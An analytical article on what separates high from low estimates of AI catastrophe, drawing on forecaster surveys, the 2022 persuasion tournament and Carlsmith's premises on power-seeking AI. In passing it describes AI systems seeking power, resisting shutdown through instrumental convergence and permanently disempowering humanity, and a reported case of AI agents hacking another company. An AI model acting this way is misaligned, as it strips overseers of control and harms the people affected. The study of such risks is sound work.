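# Which background beliefs separate high from low estimates of AI catastrophe

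## What is being compared, and how a belief can track an estimate

A catastrophe estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to an AI-caused disaster by a stated date. Researchers, forecasters and AI company staff have published such estimates for years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01%, for the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

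Larger samples show the same spread. In December 2024 AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio. Across that question and two variants, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Individual answers in an earlier round ranged from 0% to 100% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). People who work on the problem full time give higher numbers but still disagree. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which had 59 respondents in February 2026, found a median of 25% and a range from 5% to 95%.

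These people also disagree about how fast AI will advance, how hard it is to control, and whether anyone would act on a warning. If a belief reliably goes with high or low estimates, new evidence about it might bring people closer to agreement. Forecasters call a question a crux when its answer would change a person's catastrophe estimate.

### Which disaster, and by when

Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. Extinction is the narrowest outcome in common use. An existential catastrophe also includes other losses from which humanity would never recover, and a "very bad outcome" can include much more. Each wider outcome includes the narrower ones, so a consistent person's estimate can't fall as the definition widens.

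The best illustration comes from an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe one that they ran in 2023 with two groups of eleven. The "skeptics" had very low estimates, and nine of them were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The "concerned" group had high estimates and consisted of domain experts, people whom the researchers picked for their knowledge of the field. The groups gave these medians for three different outcomes:

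| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | about 20 | about 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

The same people's estimates are far apart in the top row and close together in the bottom row, which covers a much broader outcome over a much longer period.

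Estimates also depend on exactly which outcomes count as a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a world economy under $1 trillion a year or a population under one million. That definition excludes a future in which machines rule a large and permanently powerless humanity. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the study by shifting some probability to an AI "takeover" that would not count. The AI Impacts question includes such a future, so the two studies' numbers are not directly comparable. One respondent in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in a comment on that survey, guesses that an AI takeover would lead to literal extinction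 about one time in four. Someone who shares his view would give takeover about four times the probability they give extinction through takeover.

A person can give a low estimate of extinction and still expect AI to do serious harm. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2023 study, asked its standing panel about a less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, higher than the median expert's 62%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

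The meaning of an estimate also depends on its time limit. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That is a far more alarming claim than a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment with no deadline. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used three wordings of the question, one of them with a 100-year limit. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave more than 10%.

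### Medians, means and odds

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. The mean is their sum divided by their number, so a few large answers can raise it a lot. On the 100-year question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%. The effect is stronger in small groups. At the start of the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics' mean was 0.54%, more than five times their median of 0.1%, and a single forecast of 3% accounts for about half of that mean. Neither the mean nor the median shows the range of answers. Although the skeptics were supposedly like-minded, their first forecasts ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a factor of 30 million.

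Differences between estimates near zero are easy to underrate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is a tenth of a percentage point, and a rise from 15% to 26% is eleven points, but both roughly double the odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The first rise takes them from 1:999 to 2:998, and the second from 15:85 to 26:74.

Odds are the natural unit for a change of mind because of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a fixed factor, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Two people who read the same news and weigh it identically could therefore make these two moves, widening the gap between them from about 15 points to about 26.

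For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, percentage points are the better measure, since eleven points of added risk means 110 times the expected loss of a tenth of a point. The choice of measure can also reverse a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their two groups as closer on the death of 60% of humanity than on existential catastrophe. The table shows that this is true by ratio, but in percentage points the groups are further apart on the death of 60% of humanity.

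### The vocabulary of the dispute

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Some people expect it to go badly partly because of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. On that view, a machine could resist being switched off without being hostile to anyone, because almost any goal is easier to reach while it keeps running.

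Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would leave years to notice and correct mistakes, while a fast one might leave weeks. A warning shot is a harmful AI event, short of catastrophe, that could alert society to the danger. One example is a break-in that the Los Angeles Times recounts from the summer of 2026, when a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning shots to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

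The last two terms concern forecasting methods. A base rate is how often similar events have happened before. An inside view is a forecast based on the particular causes at work in the case. To predict when a new bridge will open, someone could use a base rate by looking up how late earlier bridges were, or take an inside view by studying this bridge's schedule and contractors. For a disaster with no precedent, people disagree about which earlier events are similar enough to count toward a base rate.

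### Correlation

Suppose a survey collects two numbers from each person, a belief x and a catastrophe estimate y. The correlation between them, r, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and Σ means a sum over everybody. A person who is above average on both numbers, or below average on both, adds to the top line, and a person who is high on one and low on the other subtracts from it. The bottom line scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. At 1 or −1 all the points lie on a straight line; at 0 no sloping line predicts the estimate better than its average does.

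The square of r is the share of variation that the two answers have in common, and it is usually much closer to zero than r is. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports r = −0.25 between the year in which respondents expected AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs and their estimate of extinction or disempowerment. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher estimates. But the square of −0.25 is about 0.06, so a straight-line relation to the date leaves about 94% of the variation in estimates unexplained. The estimates had a standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the mean, of 24.2 points. Using each person's date to guess their estimate would reduce the typical error only to about 23.4 points. With only 59 people, a conventional 95% margin of error around r runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

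That weak result may understate the link among people in general. One commenter on the survey observed that people who think such AI is very far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders, so the sample contains few of them, and a correlation shrinks when people in the sample have similar views. Taking logarithms of the estimates can also give a quite different r from the same people, because a correlation on raw percentages treats 0.001% and 1% as practically the same answer, though the second is a thousand times the first.

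### Two groups can differ while nothing moves inside them

The numbers below are invented. Eight people rate how hard alignment is, from 0 to 10, and give a catastrophe estimate.

| Person (invented) | Group | How hard alignment is | Catastrophe estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 2 | 1% |
| 2 | A | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | A | 4 | 1% |
| 4 | A | 4 | 3% |
| 5 | B | 6 | 21% |
| 6 | B | 6 | 23% |
| 7 | B | 8 | 21% |
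| 8 | B | 8 | 23% |

Across all eight people, the correlation is strong (r = 0.89, r² = 0.79), but within Group A it is exactly zero. The two people who rate alignment at 2 give estimates of 1% and 3%, and so do the two who rate it at 4. Group B has the same pattern at a higher level. Something separates the groups, perhaps training or the company they keep, but within either group a person's view of alignment doesn't help predict their estimate.

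Group medians hold even less information than these eight rows. Two groups give only two points, and a straight line fits any two points, so every belief on which the medians differ will seem to track the estimate perfectly. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of reading a relation between group averages as a relation between individuals.

Much of the best-known evidence has this form. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* summarises research following a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and superforecasters 0.38%. According to the summary, sceptics see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while concerned experts expect abrupt shifts, and the two groups disagree about humanity's ability to coordinate. Each of these beliefs might help explain the gap in estimates, or might merely be more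 common in one group. Recruitment makes it harder to tell which, because Rosenberg and colleagues found their concerned participants largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the wider effective altruism movement. Any opinion popular in those circles would appear as a difference between the groups, whether or not it has any bearing on catastrophe.

Group data are better for ruling out beliefs as explanations. Both 2023 groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% and 88%). Beliefs about whether such AI will arrive this century therefore cannot explain much of the gap between the groups' median estimates of catastrophe, though beliefs about which decade it will arrive in still might.

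### Four kinds of evidence, and the step to a cause

Researchers have four main ways of connecting a belief with an estimate. They can ask the same people about both and check whether the answers correlate, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) does in a survey of AI experts. They can split the estimate into steps by having each person give a probability to every premise of an argument for catastrophe, then multiplying those probabilities. They can ask for conditional forecasts, which give the chance of catastrophe if something else happens, and calculate how much learning whether it happens should change one person's estimate (its value of information) or the disagreement between two people (its value of discrimination). Finally, they can try to change a belief and then measure the estimate again, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*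 (2026) does with an audience at Harvard.

A belief can correlate closely with the estimate without producing it. Sometimes the belief is simply a component of the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030. Suppose people accept both figures and, for simplicity, treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 25% likely must then estimate 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%, and someone who thinks it is 75% likely must estimate 8%. Across such people, the belief would correlate perfectly with the estimate because of the arithmetic alone. When a belief nearly restates the estimate, as "humans will lose control of AI" does, we learn very little from a high correlation.

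A belief and an estimate may also share a cause. A person who assumes that the world usually changes slowly will tend to expect slow AI progress and a low risk of sudden extinction, and arguing them out of the first view might not change the second. Friends and colleagues could also influence both. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects trust that peers would have seen new evidence, but they could not separate that from simple deference.

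The estimate can also shape the belief. Someone who is already frightened of AI may take a job in AI safety, learn the field's concepts there and come to find instrumental convergence obvious. Someone who settled long ago on a very low estimate may look for reasons to think alignment is easy. A survey taken on a single day would show the same correlation between belief and estimate, whichever led to the other.

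## The 2022 tournament: forecasts of AI progress against forecasts of extinction

If people fear AI mainly because they expect it to advance quickly, those with high catastrophe estimates should also forecast faster progress over the next few years. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, lets us check this because the same people forecast both how AI would do on tests a few years ahead and how likely it was to wipe out humanity by 2100. They made these forecasts just before the release of ChatGPT, and some of the short-range questions now have answers.

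### Who took part and what they competed for

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields relevant to existential risk. The recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described the tournament as a project of the team led by Phil Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasting. Participants would forecast AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear war over less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. They would compete on accuracy and on how persuasive their written reasons were.

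Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers quote this procedure and some facts about the sample from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also much more likely to drop out (51% compared with 19%). Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from who was recruited or who stayed as easily as from knowledge of AI.

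The tournament had four stages. Participants made forecasts of their own, then refined the numbers and the reasons behind them in teams.

Paying people for accurate forecasts of extinction is hard because, if it happened, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. If humanity is still here in 2100, that would barely favour a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38% chance over one who gave it 3%. The first would have given survival a 99.62% chance and the second 97%, so by Bayes' rule survival would shift the odds between them by a factor of only 1.03.

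The organisers therefore offered most of the money instead for persuading others, correctly forecasting nearer events such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other participants would answer, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. This last method, reciprocal scoring, assumes that the best way to guess a well-informed group's considered answer is to work out the answer yourself. Its obvious weakness is that a participant can also do well by learning what the group usually thinks.

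### The estimates of catastrophe and extinction

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the Economist's report of the AI medians. The table lists them alongside the medians for nuclear war and for all causes combined.

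| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

The experts in the AI rows are AI experts, while those behind the nuclear figures are experts in the nuclear field. The nuclear figures come from a reader's comment on the announcement. The Forecasting Research Institute describes experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and most alike on nuclear war. But the ratio between their extinction forecasts is almost the same for both dangers, with each set of experts giving about seven or eight times the superforecasters' figure.

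Beliefs about AI could not explain the gap on nuclear risk, so part of the gap on AI may have a more general source, such as how fragile people think the world is or how they handle very small probabilities.

The group medians differed eightfold, but individual forecasts differed far more. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* covers four sets of extinction forecasts from the tournament. Even excluding answers of exactly zero, the forecast at the 95th percentile was at least 5,760 times the forecast at the 5th in every set, and 489,000 times in one. Superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros.

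### Who expected faster AI progress

In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

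The table shows the probability each group gave to what later happened. The last two AI-progress figures are instead the probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI of human-level breadth, exists. The final column divides the experts' odds by the superforecasters' odds.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio of odds |
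| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.7 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 4.3 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 3.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 4.0 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9.8 |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |

The more worried group expected more from AI in the short run than the superforecasters did. Their odds were about three or four times as high on the tests and the Olympiad, and six to eight times as high on the two disasters.

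But the first four rows make the difference in expectations look larger than it was. All four outcomes were surprises on the high side, and a modest difference between two forecasts looks larger when we compare only their upper ends. If the two groups' forecasts of the MATH score were bell curves of the same width, a shift of about half a standard deviation would raise the chance of the actual score from 9.3% to 21.4%. The other three rows would take shifts of 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations. The tournament's report, in a passage reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, describes little or no separation between the groups on how AI would do on the same three tests in 2030, which can be consistent with the differences in these rows.

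The groups differed more on questions that call for a view of AI as a whole. The median forecast for when an AI would pass a demanding Turing test, in which it has to pass for human in conversation, was 2060 among superforecasters and 2045 among experts. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, suspects that much of the disagreement was about what test scores mean. Two people can expect the same high score on MATH, but one may see it as the result of tuning a system for a narrow task and the other as a sign of growing general intelligence. If he is right, asking people to forecast the score would not reveal the belief that divides them.

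Forecasts of computing power show a similar pattern. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports the results of replacing Cotra's figures with the superforecasters'. Even with their most aggressive figures, the computation is less likely to be available than she estimated. With their most conservative ones, transformative AI by 2100 is less likely than not. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about how fast computation gets cheaper between 2025 and 2100 and how fast spending on the largest training runs grows after 2025. Because these rates compound, a small disagreement about them barely affects a three-year forecast but greatly changes a 75-year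 one.

### How much the arrival of general AI explains

Most participants in both groups thought AGI would probably arrive by 2100. Alexander, reading the report's charts, puts the superforecasters' estimate at roughly 80%. Even if the experts were certain that AGI would arrive by then, this difference alone would make their extinction estimate only 1.25 times the superforecasters', assuming AI could cause extinction only after AGI arrived. The experts' actual extinction estimate was nearly eight times the superforecasters'.

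An earlier date for AGI might matter more, because it would leave more years for something to go wrong before 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, assuming AGI exists by 2070. Their median was 1%, up from 0.38% in the tournament without that condition. This closes about a quarter of the gap to the experts' 3% in percentage points, but nearly half by ratio, since 1% is 2.6 times 0.38% and 3% is three times 1%.

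That calculation overstates how much of the gap timing explains, because the experts' 3% is not conditional on AGI by 2070, and many of them would presumably raise it if it were. But the superforecasters who answered the later survey had an unconditional median of 0.225%, so assuming AGI by 2070 raised their median more than fourfold. Expecting AGI sooner goes with a noticeably higher estimate, but superforecasters who assume an early date still end up well below the experts.

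McCluskey's impression was that the groups still disagreed widely about whether AI would have a big impact this century, and that about half of this disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would be. He met many superforecasters who suspected that the recent advances were hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before. According to the report, however, the superforecasters' lower estimates did not mainly come from expecting technical progress to slow down.

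### Comparing individuals

The organisers also compared the participants most and least concerned about AI, regardless of profession. They found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the two groups on 45 shorter-range indicators, according to a passage from the report quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement. This comparison is more direct evidence about individuals than the expert and superforecaster medians are. If the two groups broadly agree about the next few years, a strong linear relationship between short-range forecasts and fear of extinction is unlikely.

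It doesn't fully remove the problem of group differences. Experts gave higher estimates, so they presumably made up a larger share of the most concerned participants. To separate a person's beliefs from their profession, one would want the correlation for AI experts and superforecasters separately.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reported that participants who gave higher estimates for AI danger tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear dangers, and that the correlations were high. This fits the similar ratios for AI and nuclear extinction. A person's AI estimate seems to be more closely related to their general sense of how likely disasters are than to their view of the next few years of AI.

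The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The organisers are testing this skill as an early sign of who can be trusted on long-range questions, but it would be premature to treat it as one, because people near the middle of opinion may find it easier to guess what others think. The middle was low in this tournament because nearly half the participants were superforecasters with low estimates.

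These results don't include a correlation between individuals' short-range AI forecasts and their extinction estimates. The work later appeared in the International Journal of Forecasting as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, had reviewed the earlier working paper and used a language model to compare the two versions. The comparison indicated that the published version did not add the further statistical metrics and inference that had been requested, though The Unjournal acknowledges that this may be wrong.

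### Were the better forecasters more or less worried?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September. Superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

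The two groups tied overall, but the experts were more accurate on AI and the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. On AI, the experts gave the actual outcomes of the three tests and the Olympiad an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. On climate technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did in both fields, but that much change happened only in AI.

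The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, so someone who started out equally inclined to believe either group's picture of AI progress should now put about 79% on the experts' picture. The three test scores also favor the experts' picture, but they add less evidence than they seem to, because all four surprises probably have the same cause, faster improvement in language models.

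Trusting the experts more about AI progress does not require trusting their extinction estimates more. The Forecasting Research Institute correlated each participant's short-range accuracy with their long-range risk estimates. Every coefficient was close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried.

With 169 people, the 95% margin of error around a correlation of zero is about 0.15 either way. A strong relation between measured accuracy and worry is therefore unlikely, though a weak one could have gone undetected. Luck in the accuracy scores makes a relation even harder to detect. On average, it multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variation that isn't luck. If half the variation were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14,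 inside the margin of error.

It is also somewhat unclear what the scores measure. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that changed slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. A person can score well on such questions by expecting little to happen, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at judging a technology that might bring drastic change.

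Accuracy is also different from optimism about AI progress. Two people can score equally badly because one expected too much progress and the other too little. If the first is afraid and the second is not, fear will correlate strongly with expected progress but not with accuracy. The result is therefore some evidence about whose estimates to trust, but very little about whether expecting rapid progress makes people afraid.

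One commenter on the tournament's announcement offered a counterexample. The forecasting group Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford had done especially well in Alexander's yearly forecasting contests, and all three gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter conceded that three cases from overlapping communities are weak evidence.

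### When AI advanced faster than expected

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the year after the tournament provided a different kind of rough test, because AI progress outran many people's expectations. According to a leak, GPT-4 cost about $63 million to train. The median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 had been $35 million among superforecasters and $65 million among experts. If expected progress drives estimates of catastrophe, those estimates should have risen.

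Metaculus's estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later, according to Astral Codex Ten. A proportional rise would have taken the tournament's superforecasters from about 2% to about 5%. But when the organisers asked a few participants in May 2023 whether they wanted to change their forecasts, most did not.

Alexander's explanation is that recent events mainly showed AI arriving sooner, and most participants already expected AGI by 2100. They disagreed about whether it would cause a catastrophe. He doubts that people who put the risk of extinction at 0.4% considered whether earlier AGI would leave less time for alignment work. The Metaculus forecasts are weaker evidence than they look, because different people may have been forecasting there by the end of the year. Few participants were recalled, but the same people gave estimates before and after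 a large surprise about AI progress, and their estimates of disaster hardly changed.

### Were these the right people to ask?

McCluskey wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the participants he met. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and that the organisers had chosen them because they had published something respectable on one of the dangers. Alexander objects that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had not encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He gives the hypothetical example of an "AI expert" who builds robot arms. He doubts that even a clever person could absorb the subject in a couple of months of discussion shared with a dozen other questions.

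The tournament's format made this worse. McCluskey counted 59 questions in the persuasion rounds, and the organisers asked each participant to focus on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as takeoff speed.

McCluskey's evidence is limited, since the organisers divided participants into teams and he saw only a small fraction of them. Alexander rejects the idea that the forecasters were incompetent. Both groups used past data sensibly and reached similar answers where that data was clear, as with pandemics or global warming, but they disagreed about things that had never happened. The institute tested the complaint about shallow discussion in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and the disagreement persisted after much longer discussion.

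People new to the subject may estimate the risk of extinction without connecting it to their other beliefs about AI. Their short-range forecasts would then show little relation to their extinction estimates, even if the two are closely related among people who have thought the question through.

There is some evidence that such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but it was only a prediction.

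Alexander's reaction shows that an estimate can also change when beliefs about AI do not. Before the tournament, he put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%. After seeing the results, he lowered it to between 20% and 25% because many careful people disagreed with him, although he found the sceptics' arguments unconvincing and had learned nothing new about AI.

### What the short-range questions leave out

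Even a perfect measurement of the link would have limited meaning, because few of the short-range questions had much to do with danger. A score on MATH measures how well a system solves math problems, not whether it is aligned, whether it could overpower people who tried to stop it, or whether governments would act on a warning. Two people could agree on every test score through 2030 and still disagree completely about those three questions.

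The agreement on short-range questions is therefore evidence against the idea that the gap exists simply because worried people expect much better AI within a few years. Different beliefs about later progress, or about what powerful AI would do, could still explain it.

The next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute singles out several AI questions, including whether Bostrom says AGI exists, the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries, and software and information services' share of the American economy. A yes from Bostrom would favour the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one. Neither answer would directly test whether such a system is safe.

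## Estimates split into steps: which premise carries the disagreement

Participants in the 2022 tournament gave a single probability of extinction from AI, so two of them could reach the same low number for different reasons. One might doubt that powerful AI will exist this century, while the other expects it to exist and stay under control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) can distinguish these views because it divides an argument for existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Another 33 people later assigned probabilities to all or most of the same premises.

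### The six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, but they don't have to match humans at everything. They make plans to pursue objectives, and they model the world well enough to represent what they would gain from power over people.

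In shortened form, the premises and Carlsmith's original probabilities are:

1. **Timelines (65%).** By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives (80%).** There are strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
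4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** That loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This can include a future in which people survive under the permanent rule of machines, an outcome that the 2023 adversarial collaboration excluded.

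Because each probability assumes the earlier premises, the chance that all six are true is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith reported the product of his premise probabilities as about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

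### Who else answered

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, invited reviews from several philosophers, AI safety researchers and others, twelve of whom gave probabilities. It also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., which supplies superforecasters' forecasts. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered separately. They then debated their views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and the group made its last forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

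The table gives the lowest, median and highest answers as percentages. It leaves out a few answers that respondents gave in words or as two alternatives.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 65 | 10 / 70 / over 99 | 5 / 67.5 / 91.5 | 80 |
| Incentives | 80 | 20 / 80 / 90 | 20 / 85 / 100 | 90 |
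| Alignment difficulty | 40 | 0.1 / 57.5 / 80 | 5 / 50 / 100 | 58 |
| High-impact failures | 65 | 10 / 65 / 95 | 0.001 / 30 / 100 | 25 |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 0.5 or less / 50 / 95 | 0 / 13.5 / 70 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | 95 | under 0.1 / 85 / 98 | 0.1 / 76.5 / 100 | 40 |
| Overall estimate | 5 | 0.00002 / 2.75 / over 77 | 0 / 0.3 / 15 | 1 |

The reviewer who gave the catastrophe premise less than 0.1% may have misread it, and the next lowest answer was 50%.

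People differ by many percentage points on almost every premise. The total is the product of the premises' probabilities, so the ratio between two people's answers determines how much their disagreement changes it. Moving a premise from 90% to 80% lowers the total by only about a ninth, while moving it from 10% to 0.1% makes the total a hundred times smaller. Measured by ratio, people agree most about incentives. The reviewers disagree most about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and the superforecasters about the last three premises.

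### Splitting the gap between two people

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to divide a disagreement among the premises. If one person's total is H and another's is L, and their answers to premise i are hᵢ and lᵢ, then

log(H/L) = log(h₁/l₁) + log(h₂/l₂) + … + log(h₆/l₆)

Dividing each term on the right by the left side gives that premise's share of the gap. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, are convenient to compare because each one's overall estimate equals the product of his six answers.

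| Premise | Lifland | Garfinkel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 18% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 3% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 37% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 14% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 5% |
| All six | 30% | 0.4% | 74 | 100% |

On a log scale, alignment difficulty accounts for 37% of the disagreement (log 5 / log 74 = 0.70/1.87). Garfinkel doubted Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence and thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power.

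Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave a total of 0.5%, almost the same as Garfinkel's. But disempowerment makes up 34% of the gap between his estimate and Lifland's, timelines 24% and alignment difficulty only about 16%. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily in most scenarios, partly because many actors would be competing and other AI systems would help.

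If Garfinkel adopted Lifland's figure for alignment difficulty, his total would rise fivefold, to about 2%. The same change would raise Aschenbrenner's total to only about 1%. Changing any single premise would leave both totals far below 30%.

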